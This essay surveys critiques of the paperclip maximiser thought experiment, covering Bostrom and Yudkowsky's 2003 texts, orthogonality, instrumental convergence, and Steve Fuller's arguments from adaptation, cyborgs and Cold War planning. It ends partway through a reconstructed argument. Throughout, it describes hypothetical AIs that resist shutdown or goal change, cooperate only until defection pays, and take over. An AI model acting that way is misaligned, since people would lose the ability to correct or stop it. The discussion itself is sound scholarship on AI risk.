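# Critiques of the Paperclip Maximiser and the Superintelligence Thought Experiment as an Account of AI Catastrophe

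## The paperclip maximiser and the argument behind it

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is a superintelligence, meaning its intellect is far beyond that of the best human minds. It has no hostility towards people, but it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Humanity dies as a side effect because people depend on the same matter and energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the example in 2003. It has since become the standard example of an AI catastrophe without malice, and people who think such a catastrophe is unlikely, or expect it to look quite different, often criticise it.

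Longer versions of the story begin modestly. In *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, a machine of roughly human ability collects paperclips, earns money to buy more, or starts to manufacture them. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a later version of the entry on the Alignment Forum, the machine then improves its own intelligence so that it can make more paperclips, using each gain to reach the next until it far exceeds human ability. It never reconsiders its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped valuing them.

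Paperclips are a deliberately dull choice. Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and paperclips don't stir emotions as curing cancer or winning a war would. But the story also works with nobler goals. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed at once by killing every human being, and one that measured happiness by counting smiles could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

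### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known public mention of the paperclip example is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical technology. He wrote that hostile AIs would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that if this seems stupid to people, it is because they judge it with all their human moral equipment. He did not introduce the example or present it as new.

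Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August of the same year. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page paper that he describes as a cartoonish sketch, mentions paperclips in two sentences. One illustrates the claim that artificial minds need not share human motives: a superintelligence could have a wholly arbitrary aim, such as making paperclips, and would resist every attempt to change it. The other comes in a passage on risks, where a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories.

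It is unclear who thought of the paperclip example first. Yudkowsky's message came out more than four months before the conference, but academics submit conference papers well in advance, so the two men may have been writing at about the same time. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky has claimed the idea, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembers sending. The LessWrong Wiki credited Bostrom, while an editor of the Alignment Forum's wiki replaced a line about conversations between the two men with Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

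### Two readings of the mistake

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The paperclip maximiser is misaligned in every version of the thought experiment, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to explain differently how it becomes misaligned.

On Bostrom's account, the danger is that programmers specify the wrong goal, which AI researchers now call an outer alignment failure. In his 2003 paper, he assumes that designers choose a superintelligence's original motivations. He recommends giving it an explicit top goal, because a machine that starts with a friendly one would have every reason to keep it.

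Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something else. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the intended lesson was about inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. This fits the way engineers make present-day AI systems. They adjust a vast number of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals, and the system acquires whatever internal aims happen to produce good scores. If such a system became superintelligent, the best way to satisfy its aim might be to fill the universe with some tiny molecular structure, perhaps shaped a little like a paperclip. The word "squiggle" in the entry's newer title refers to such a structure.

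Yudkowsky and his colleagues now argue for this second reading. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, discusses the "alien drives" that emerge from training and the difficulty of predicting something that people have grown rather than crafted. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler writes that rocket scientists can navigate precisely even to unfamiliar destinations, whereas AI companies are still practising alchemy when they aim their systems at particular goals.

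In a popular version, a factory owner orders paperclips and the machine obeys too literally. Neither 2003 text contains that order, though Bostrom came closer to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky has complained that it distorts the example. Someone who fears a badly worded instruction can work on the wording, but if training can leave a system with a goal that nobody stated, even a perfect statement of human wishes does not solve the problem, because the system may never adopt it. The rest of the argument applies to either mistake, since both produce the same kind of machine.

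### The terms of the argument

In 2003, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue therefore does not qualify. He deliberately leaves the material open, so a superintelligence could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue" (brain tissue grown in a laboratory). He excludes corporations and the scientific community. Although they achieve things no individual could, he judges them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single person. For example, he points out that one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

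The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

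Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is his answer to the many people whose first response is that such a clever mind would see that its task was pointless, or would work out what is morally right and do that. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Likewise, even if there are objective moral facts, and everyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still outplan everybody. The thesis is therefore about which minds are possible, not how probable a given goal is or how easy it would be to install. Bostrom claims separately that a machine that values only the digits of pi would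 probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The sand-counter and the paperclip maximiser have unrelated final goals, but both would achieve more with extra computers and energy, and less if someone switched them off. Bostrom discusses five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the machine does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes this version in order to reply to it, and accepts that AIs are not "automatically nice".

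A modest goal is not necessarily safe either. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But if the machine has no better use for the resources and checking has no relevant downside, it will keep checking and acquiring more resources to do so.

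Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom thought takeoff might be "a matter of days rather than years" because he expected reaching human level to be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Software is also easy to copy, and a capable program could improve its own code. In a slow takeoff, people might hand the economy's work over to machines task by task for thirty years. According to the Alignment Forum entry, a paperclip catastrophe could happen in a slow takeoff too, because an AI system of barely general ability might take over a heavily automated society with some fairly narrow trick.

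A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, because a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease and local allies had helped the Spaniards a great deal. A later commenter replied that an AI could also have human allies, and might win what looked like a war between human factions.

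An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2009) instead refers to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the drastic curtailment of its potential. Under that definition, the paperclip future counts as a curtailment rather than an extinction, because the maximiser is itself an Earth-originating intelligence. An existential catastrophe can happen without mass death. Bostrom's 2003 paper, for example, describes a false utopia that people today might judge desirable but in which humanity has irreversibly lost things essential to its flourishing.

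### From goal to extinction

With these terms in hand, the argument behind the story runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its final goal gives no weight to human life. The orthogonality thesis makes this possible, and a mistake in specifying the goal or in training the system makes it actual.
3. With almost any such goal, the system does better if it has more resources, keeps its goal intact and stays switched on. This is instrumental convergence.
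4. People are in the way. Their bodies, farms and cities contain useful matter and energy, and they might try to switch the system off or change its goal.
5. During takeoff or after it, the system gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that people can no longer stop it.
6. The system takes what people need in order to live and removes them as a threat, and humanity dies out.

Bostrom gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Oxford Martin School's page on the book introduces the argument by comparing humans with gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine more intelligent than they are. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, reduces it to three premises. A superintelligence could take control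 of every resource on Earth, its intelligence would not determine its final goals, and all such systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible. The outline concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 of the outline is stronger than what Bostrom wrote in 2012. He wrote that a wide range of goals give reasons to seek the same means, and that "many intelligent agents" will therefore do so. His reasoning leads to unlimited acquisition if a superintelligence has no serious rivals and can gather resources with little effort, so the most alarming form of step 3 depends on step 5. An agent without the technology may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and one that faces others of similar power has strategic considerations that, he admits, nobody yet fully understands.

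A machine's past good behaviour would not be much reassurance. Bostrom grants that people might arrange things so that a machine built to calculate pi can produce the most digits by promoting human welfare. The machine would cooperate while that arrangement held, but it would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

Both theses are still standard teaching. *Week 4*, the unit on threat models in a fellowship syllabus on MIT's website, lists as its first learning objective explaining the theses and why they are central to concerns about advanced AI.

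### What the story adds

None of the six steps mentions paperclips, and the story fills in much that they leave open. These additions matter most when someone treats the story as a catastrophe scenario, a sequence of events leading to catastrophe that people use to estimate a risk or prepare for it. People dispute whether anyone ever meant the story as a forecast. Critics, including the sociologist Steve Fuller, attack the story's five additions more than the numbered steps.

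- There is one agent, and it has one fixed goal. Bostrom's 2003 case for a goal that never changes applies, as he says, to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubts that human beings have one. In 2012 he lists situations in which an agent might rewrite its own goals, for instance to win the trust of a partner in a deal. He also considers populations of software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons.

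- People and institutions barely respond. Human beings appear in the story first as programmers who make a mistake and then as raw material. In between, no government acts, no engineer notices anything odd, and no rival company builds a defence. Step 5 has people losing the contest, whereas in the story there is hardly a contest at all. What is missing is adaptive capacity, the ability of people and institutions to change their tools, skills, rules and habits quickly enough to limit a harm or recover from it.

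- The outcome is total extinction. A superintelligence that won control might leave some people alive, or all of them. That could still be disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over the course of events, with or without loss of life. It could be an existential catastrophe as well, if the loss of potential were permanent and drastic enough.

- A clean line separates humans from the machine. The people are on one side with human purposes, and the machine is on the other with an alien one. Enhanced minds do appear in Bostrom's 2003 paper, but chiefly as a benefit that a friendly superintelligence might confer once it exists.

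- There are no human–machine hybrids, meaning systems whose thinking or acting is shared between people and machines. The narrowest kind is the cyborg, a single person whose body or mind is physically joined to a machine, perhaps through a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Bostrom took up brain implants in his 2014 book, but the story has no place for them, or for teams of people and AI systems, or for institutions that both run together. His definition of superintelligence pushes the same way. A company of people and AI systems could outdo every individual alive and still fail to qualify, so long as it remained as loosely integrated as companies are now, while a sufficiently clever mass of laboratory-grown brain tissue would pass.

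## Steve Fuller's objection

Steve Fuller is a professor of sociology at the University of Warwick and a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use science and technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. He regards Bostrom as a founder of the same movement. Fuller set out his objection in two articles for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In the first, from September 2015, he criticises the paperclip maximiser and calls Bostrom's idea of risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". In the second, from March 2016, he discusses existential risk in general and how to plan for it. The two articles contain three arguments, about adaptation, cyborgs and partial disasters. Fuller does not separate them, but they rest on different premises, so one can fail without the others failing.

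### Two attitudes to risk

All three arguments draw on a contrast between the precautionary and proactionary principles. Someone who follows the precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a possible threat, and so sets high standards for new technologies. In a conversation that Revkin quotes in *Meet "Death of Science" author John Horgan and Steve Fuller*, Fuller traces this attitude back to the Hippocratic oath and finds a modern version in the European Union's environmental rules. Someone who follows the proactionary principle treats the same uncertainty as an opportunity, almost as a fair gamble. In the Futures Podcast interview *Transhumanism and Risk w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, Fuller credits the term to the transhumanist philosopher Max More. He takes the entrepreneur as his model and gives the example of Henry Ford, who he says cleared the horses off the roads in little over ten years.

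In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Lipińska made the proactionary principle the basis of a political programme. Scalambrino's favourable review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska* (2014), quotes their summary, in which precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcomes and proactionary ones try to promote the best opportunities. Fuller and Lipińska add that giving harm more weight than benefit is humane only if you think disruption to your usual way of being is the worst thing that can happen to you.

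Bostrom is on the precautionary side, since he asks how to prevent the worst that a superintelligence could do. Fuller would rather ask what opportunities such an upheaval might create. But Fuller needs further premises to establish how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be, because neither follows from an attitude to uncertainty.

### The argument from adaptation

Fuller's first complaint in the 2015 article is that Bostrom "severely underestimates the adaptive capacity of human intelligence".

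1. People who take a coming disaster seriously invent things that turn out to be useful even if it never happens.
2. The Cold War showed this on a large scale.
3. People would respond to a superintelligence with the same inventiveness.
4. In the paperclip story they hardly respond at all.
5. The story therefore underrates people, and makes total defeat look more likely than it is.

Fuller borrows several ideas to support the first premise. One is antifragility, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for gaining from shocks instead of merely withstanding them. Another is "risk intelligence", the philosopher Dylan Evans's phrase, which Fuller uses for people's capacity to greatly improve their lives when the future is radically uncertain. Fuller also compares preparing for disaster to a vaccine, which turns a potential liability into a benefit.

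*The intelligence explosion revisited (2018)*, a critique of Bostrom's assumptions, gives some independent support for looking beyond raw brainpower. It distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. People could fall behind a machine in cognitive capacity and still improve in techne. But the machine would have tools too, so the distinction doesn't settle whether people or the machine would have the advantage.

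Fuller is right about the fourth premise, but the argument behind the story needs only that people lose. He denies that they would in his third premise, but the evidence for this is thin. Nuclear war threatened people with weapons that other people controlled, and the planners on each side were about as clever as those on the other. A superintelligence would also adapt, perhaps faster than people.

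Speed matters to Fuller's case more than he admits in the 2015 article. In *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, 2014), a philosophy student at the University of North Texas asked him about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans will soon merge with machines. Fuller replied that computing power may grow quickly while societies absorb it much more slowly, so the merger will come later than Kurzweil thinks and "we'll have time to get used to it". That is reasonable to expect in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a system could act before society had absorbed it.

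### The missing cyborgs

In his second argument, Fuller claims that the thought experiment requires "a strong ontological distinction between humans and superintelligent artefacts", meaning that the two are fundamentally different kinds of thing. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks. He thinks that science fiction has moved on from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots* to William Gibson's novels, in which human and computer futures blend, but that Bostrom has stayed with the older picture.

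Fuller makes two claims. The more modest one is a forecast that people will increasingly combine with machines, through implants and by moving parts of their lives online. If so, a scenario with humans on one side and a machine on the other leaves out many possible futures. The bolder claim is that being human is only contingently tied to the body of *Homo sapiens*. Fuller told the Texas students that animals and machines would probably come to count as human too. He also described the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms everything, as a "merging of minds" in which no single mind rules the others.

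Fuller identifies a real gap in the story with the modest claim, but he overstates his case in saying that Bostrom refuses to consider the bolder one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open what a mind is made of. The bolder claim is also a weaker objection than it seems. If humanity could continue in other bodies, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, provided that whatever came next kept something of what people value, but a paperclip maximiser would keep none of it. An implant would protect people from a machine that used their atoms as raw material only if the implant enabled them to resist it.

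### Planning from the day after

The third argument, which Fuller sketches in 2015 and develops in 2016, is about what planners should prepare for. He thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and he gives the worst climate forecasts as an example.

1. People are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity.
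2. They are not so weak that they could not recover from the mistakes they make in the normal advance of science and technology.
3. Planners should therefore imagine that a partial disaster has already happened, and develop what the survivors would need.
4. This is politically easier than prevention, and the results improve ordinary life even if the disaster never comes.

Fuller compares worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal damnation. In both cases, he says, an enormous loss makes up for a tiny probability. But he assumes that the probability of extinction is tiny, which is part of the dispute. Those who accept the argument from goal to extinction regard catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence, so their worry does not depend on a tiny probability.

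The first step has a similar problem. Someone can fear a paperclip maximiser without believing that humans could design a weapon that kills everyone. They need only believe that humans could build something more capable than themselves, which might then find a way to kill everyone even if humans could not.

For the practical side of his argument, Fuller borrows a distinction from Peter Bleed's 1986 archaeology paper on hunting weapons. A reliable artefact is overdesigned to withstand every stress its makers can anticipate, most of which never occur. A maintainable artefact is underdesigned, but its user can easily replace parts when something unexpected breaks it. A bridge built for several times its normal load is reliable, and a bicycle whose owner can mend it at the roadside is maintainable. Fuller wants societies to be more maintainable because the worst disasters may be ones that nobody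 has listed. He is especially concerned with the combined effects of trends that are harmless separately. He proposes that social scientists show such scenarios to experts and lay people, ask what vital thing would be lost in each, and use the answers to guide innovation.

Fuller is inconsistent about the Cold War. In 2015 he described its preparations as overdesign that proved useful anyway, but in 2016 he cited them in favour of maintainable, underdesigned systems. Building such systems may still be good advice. A hospital that can work on paper when its software fails is better off, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. But the machine in the paperclip argument, unlike a broken bicycle, has a reason to stop anyone who tries to repair it.

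### What the Cold War shows

Most of Fuller's evidence for both adaptation and day-after planning comes from Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. *How Many Can Be Saved* (Kahn, 1959) rejected the common belief that an all-out nuclear war would mean mutual annihilation, and argued that it would be a limited catastrophe, though perhaps an unprecedented one. According to Fuller, Kahn asked how to rebuild after a war that had killed a quarter to a half of the world's population, and concluded that the necessary technologies had to be ready beforehand. Fuller adds that "we did largely follow Kahn's advice", and that Silicon Valley is part of the reward.

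Some of the advice was poorly received. According to *Herman Kahn*, an encyclopaedia entry, he wanted a network of shelters that he thought could cut American deaths from 30 million to 10 million. The Eisenhower administration rejected the plan, and in 1959 he took leave from RAND to promote civil defence on a national lecture tour. Drell and von Hippel (1976) described the American civil defence programme as still "largely inactive". The United States did spend heavily on military research, which is what Fuller mostly has in mind, but that is different from preparing a society to survive the aftermath of a nuclear war.

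Kahn also differed less from Bostrom than Fuller suggests. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, says that he worked both on ways to prevent war and on how to "fight, survive, and terminate a war, should it occur". One question he listed was whether the existing system really risked ending all human life. He argued that even the shelters would help prevent war, because the Soviet Union would be less likely to attack a country that had them. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, also treats genetic problems as one of the risks that might make leaders hesitate to go to war, whereas Fuller says Kahn saw a benefit in radiation because more genetic mutations would lead to more tolerance of human diversity.

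Fuller also writes that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms", since none of the worst scenarios came true. But nobody had to recover from those scenarios, so the period cannot show how well people would have recovered. It may show that prevention worked. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, takes roughly this view. The study, available from Atomic Archive, says it was reasonable to suppose that leaders were deterred partly by extreme uncertainty about the effects of an attack and partly by the certainty that even the smallest effects would be enormous. Its chapter on civil defence reports that some observers think civil defence strengthens deterrence, while others think a vigorous programme would persuade people that they could survive a nuclear war.

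Luck may also explain why humanity survived the Cold War. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Fuller told the Texas students that the Cold War had given humanity many opportunities to test the idea that civilisations like ours destroy themselves. But there was only one Cold War, on one planet, and survival is weak evidence in any case, because if humanity had destroyed itself there might have been nobody left to consider the evidence.

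Fuller may still be right that preparing for war produces useful inventions. His most familiar example is the internet, which he says was a network developed in case a nuclear attack took down the telephone system. This conflates two projects. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed such a network, in which small blocks of a message could travel around destroyed links, but nobody built it as he had planned. The Defense Department's research agency began the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in the late 1960s, mainly so that researchers at different sites could share scarce and expensive computers. Its engineers drew on Baran's work, and former heads of the agency have disagreed about how much military needs influenced the project. An important idea behind the internet therefore came from planning for nuclear war, but Fuller's account of why the network exists is too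 simple.

Fuller's other examples are harder to believe. He writes that Kahn's projections gave grounds in the 1960s for promoting racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments, but campaigners for both had ample reasons of their own.

Kahn does support Fuller on one point. According to Rising Powers Initiative's *Kahn, Herman*, a summary of his later views, Kahn thought it immoral for a government to pursue deterrence without any plan for its failure. Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe might also fail, so someone ought to plan in advance for what comes next. But this is a reason to pursue both prevention and day-after planning, while Fuller presents planning as the better alternative.

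### Learning takes survivors

Fuller cites the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "relative advantage of backwardness" to explain why a damaged world might rebuild quickly. Countries that industrialise late can do it faster because they learn from earlier ones without repeating every step. Fuller thinks humanity after a catastrophe would be able to learn from humanity before it in the same way.

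The comparison holds only in part, because latecomers could buy machines and hire engineers from countries that were still functioning, while after a global catastrophe there might be only books, ruins and whoever remembered how things worked. In Atomic Archive's chapter on a large Soviet attack, recovery depends on whether enough people and resources survive and whether the survivors can organise themselves. Other countries might help or pose further danger. Kahn's critics doubted how orderly people would be in such conditions. A 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear policy, objects that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

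Existential catastrophe is a harder case for antifragility, because nobody would be left to learn from it or benefit. The philosopher Robert Frodeman, who had co-organised the Texas class, makes this point in *Blank and Pitiless* (2020), a review of a later book by Fuller. He describes the proactionary attitude as leaping into the unknown, confident that we can clean up any mess. He replies that technologies have been able to destroy humanity since the atom bomb, and that some losses would outweigh any later benefit. His example is "gray goo", an imagined swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes all life on Earth, much like the paperclip maximiser. He thinks Fuller does not take such risks seriously.

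Fuller partly answers this with the first step of his argument about partial disasters, that people cannot make anything that would kill everyone. If that is true, there will always be survivors to learn. But he asserts it in a single sentence, although his whole case for starting from the day after depends on it.

Survivors might not be enough for recovery, either. A nuclear weapon is spent once it has gone off. The Atomic Archive study assumes that the war would end after the attack, but admits that this is a simplification and might prove wrong. With a misaligned superintelligence it probably would be wrong, because the system that caused the disaster would still be there, with the same goal and more resources. People could survive and have no power to rebuild anything. Kahn's kind of planning suits disasters that end, which may include many serious AI accidents but not disempowerment.

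### Who bears the losses

Fuller accepts that progress will be painful. "Lives will be lost along the way", he says in the Futures Podcast interview, and he criticises other transhumanists for avoiding the subject. He wants volunteers to be free to take part in dangerous experiments, with insurance and compensation for them or their families, much as societies honour soldiers. If a volunteer dies, the rest of us probably learn from it. In an interview with Joseph Savirimuthu, he applies to humanity as a whole the saying that whatever does not kill me makes me stronger, adding that the two uses of "me" may refer to different groups of people.

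Reviewers of *The Proactionary Imperative* focused on this. In *A Manifesto for Playing God with Human Evolution*, a review for New Scientist, Elliott (2014) treats the book as a reminder of why medical ethics exists. In an excerpt that the Genetic Literacy Project republished, he quotes Fuller and Lipińska on a regime that would "permit many harms along the way" for the long-term benefit of its survivors, and on people who may turn out to have been "sacrificed for science". He thinks they show little awareness of how this might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities, whose mistreatment led to the current rules on research. For him, the real issue is who would be expected to take the risks. Scalambrino repeats the question but doesn't consider it a reason to dismiss the book, which he calls "truly foundational".

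Fuller and Lipińska want everyone to help steer research by investing their money and their biology. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith object that people have very unequal information with which to make these decisions. They add that a lack of faith in government expertise does not disprove its value. They also doubt that the programme is an imperative, since its religious outlook is only one of several. Still, they credit the book with a serious attempt to bring fairness into transhumanism, as did the journal Sociological Imagination.

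Fuller's later work has also faced this charge. Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, finds that another of Fuller's books leads to "a call for maximal human experimentation". Frodeman doubts that the workers who suffered in the industrial revolution would have agreed to suffer for the sake of later generations.

The objection is stronger when applied to superintelligence than the reviewers made it. Fuller's safeguards are consent and compensation. A patient can volunteer for a risky treatment, and if it goes wrong the patient's family can collect the insurance. But nobody can volunteer on behalf of eight billion people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Fuller partly concedes this at the end of the 2015 article. After arguing that people tend to come to want the world they expect to get, he writes that those who fail to survive a transition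 would not necessarily agree that it had been worthwhile.

### Fuller on present-day AI

Fuller accepts that AI can do harm. In 2014 he told the Texas students that systems that work against the people they serve without adequate warning were a nearer threat than the singularity. He blamed much of the then-recent financial collapse on machines that traded with one another using algorithms that the people supposedly in control did not understand. The fault, he thought, was human ignorance, not malice in the computers. Bostrom could agree with all of this, since the paperclip maximiser bears no malice either.

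In November 2025, Fuller returned to the distinction between people and machines in the Futures Podcast episode *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*. He says that generative AI is not "some foreign entity" that might eat our minds, because we have already fed our minds to it. He argues that its results surprise us partly because we have never properly read what we produced. He estimates that about 80% of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread, and he hopes AI will put them to use.

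Fuller is repeating his cyborg argument with better evidence. The language models of 2025 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, unlike the machine in the 2003 versions of the story. But what a system learns from does not settle what it will aim at, so Soares's worry about "alien drives" still stands.

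## Whether the paperclip maximiser is an illustration or a prediction

Fuller treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast and objects that the future it describes is unlikely. The most common defence is that nobody meant it as a forecast. On this view, the example is meant to show only that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, so it can leave out governments, engineers and cyborgs, just as a physics exercise can leave out friction. The 2003 texts mostly support this reading, though Bostrom also used the example in a passage about risks.

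In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) defends the paperclip example against Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine. Shermer had argued that people who fear AI project human traits such as vengefulness onto computers. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology". Torres replies that AI doesn't need malice or emotion to be dangerous, just as builders don't need to hate ants to destroy their colonies when they put up a suburb.

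This is a good answer to Shermer, but it doesn't settle Torres's disagreement with Pinker. In the passage Shermer quotes, Pinker also says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and Torres disagree about which goals machines are likely to have, and the paperclip example is not evidence about that. Torres concedes that "no one really knows" how probable an intelligence explosion is, but also endorses Bostrom's view that doom is the default outcome of superintelligence, which is a prediction that needs support beyond the paperclip example.

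*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible in theory, then go on as if they had shown that one is likely. The post suggests that this may have led effective altruists to give AI work too high a priority.

### What a thought experiment can establish

An imagined case can refute a general claim. If someone holds that any sufficiently intelligent being must value human life, a coherent description of one that doesn't is a counterexample. But the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence devoted to nursing the sick as readily as one devoted to making paperclips. Finding out which is more likely requires looking at how people build AI systems and what training tends to produce.

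The case for instrumental convergence has a similar gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the claim that such agents will seek it, and criticises arguments that move straight from the first to the second. Money would help almost anyone do almost anything, for example, but few people rob banks. A superintelligence might have less to fear from the police, but that depends on its circumstances as well as its goal.

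The example also cannot show what else would happen in the meantime, and much of the disagreement is about this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk from AI, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts.

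Two of the guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require hugely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. The paperclip story can't be used to settle their disagreement, because it leaves out the defences LeCun describes.

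### Whether the story has shaped policy

Critics reply that a vivid example can work as a forecast, whatever its inventors intended. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* credits Bostrom's book, more than any other, with turning AI safety from a "silly" concern into a "serious" one. The article doubts the book's conclusion, which it considers easy to imagine but dependent on a great many things going wrong. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) argues that such speculation influences research, industry, the media and politics, while flawed and harmful AI systems are already in wide use.

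Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, give examples of political influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made AI companies liable for some harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and his co-authors worry that such efforts draw attention away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

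These examples show that the fear of extinction reached politicians, but not that the paperclip story had much to do with it. The Center for AI Safety's statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a legislator could support safety testing without imagining a machine with one absurd goal. The review also lists the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is odd because he has publicly dismissed the danger. Measuring the influence of the paperclip story itself would require finding out how politicians and voters picture an AI catastrophe.

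The review is more convincing about academic writing. Bareis and colleagues found few papers that considered infrastructure, politics, corporate power or how people might act. The paperclip story leaves out much the same things. Whether or not the story caused these omissions, papers that make forecasts cannot be excused for them on the grounds that the story is only an illustration.

### Two notions of intelligence

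Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object more fundamentally that the example's one point, even if true, cannot support the argument it is supposed to illustrate. They reconstruct that argument as follows.

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

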